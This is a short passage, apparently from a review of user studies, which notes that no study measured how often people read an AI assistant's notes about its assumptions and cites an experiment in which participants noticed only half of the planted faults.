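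Such an experiment could also measure how often people read the assistant's notes, which none of these studies did. Stating an assumption in a note helps only if people read it. The closest evidence is discouraging. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the people who answered no questions said they had noticed only half of the planted faults, even though the requirements were on the screen beside them.
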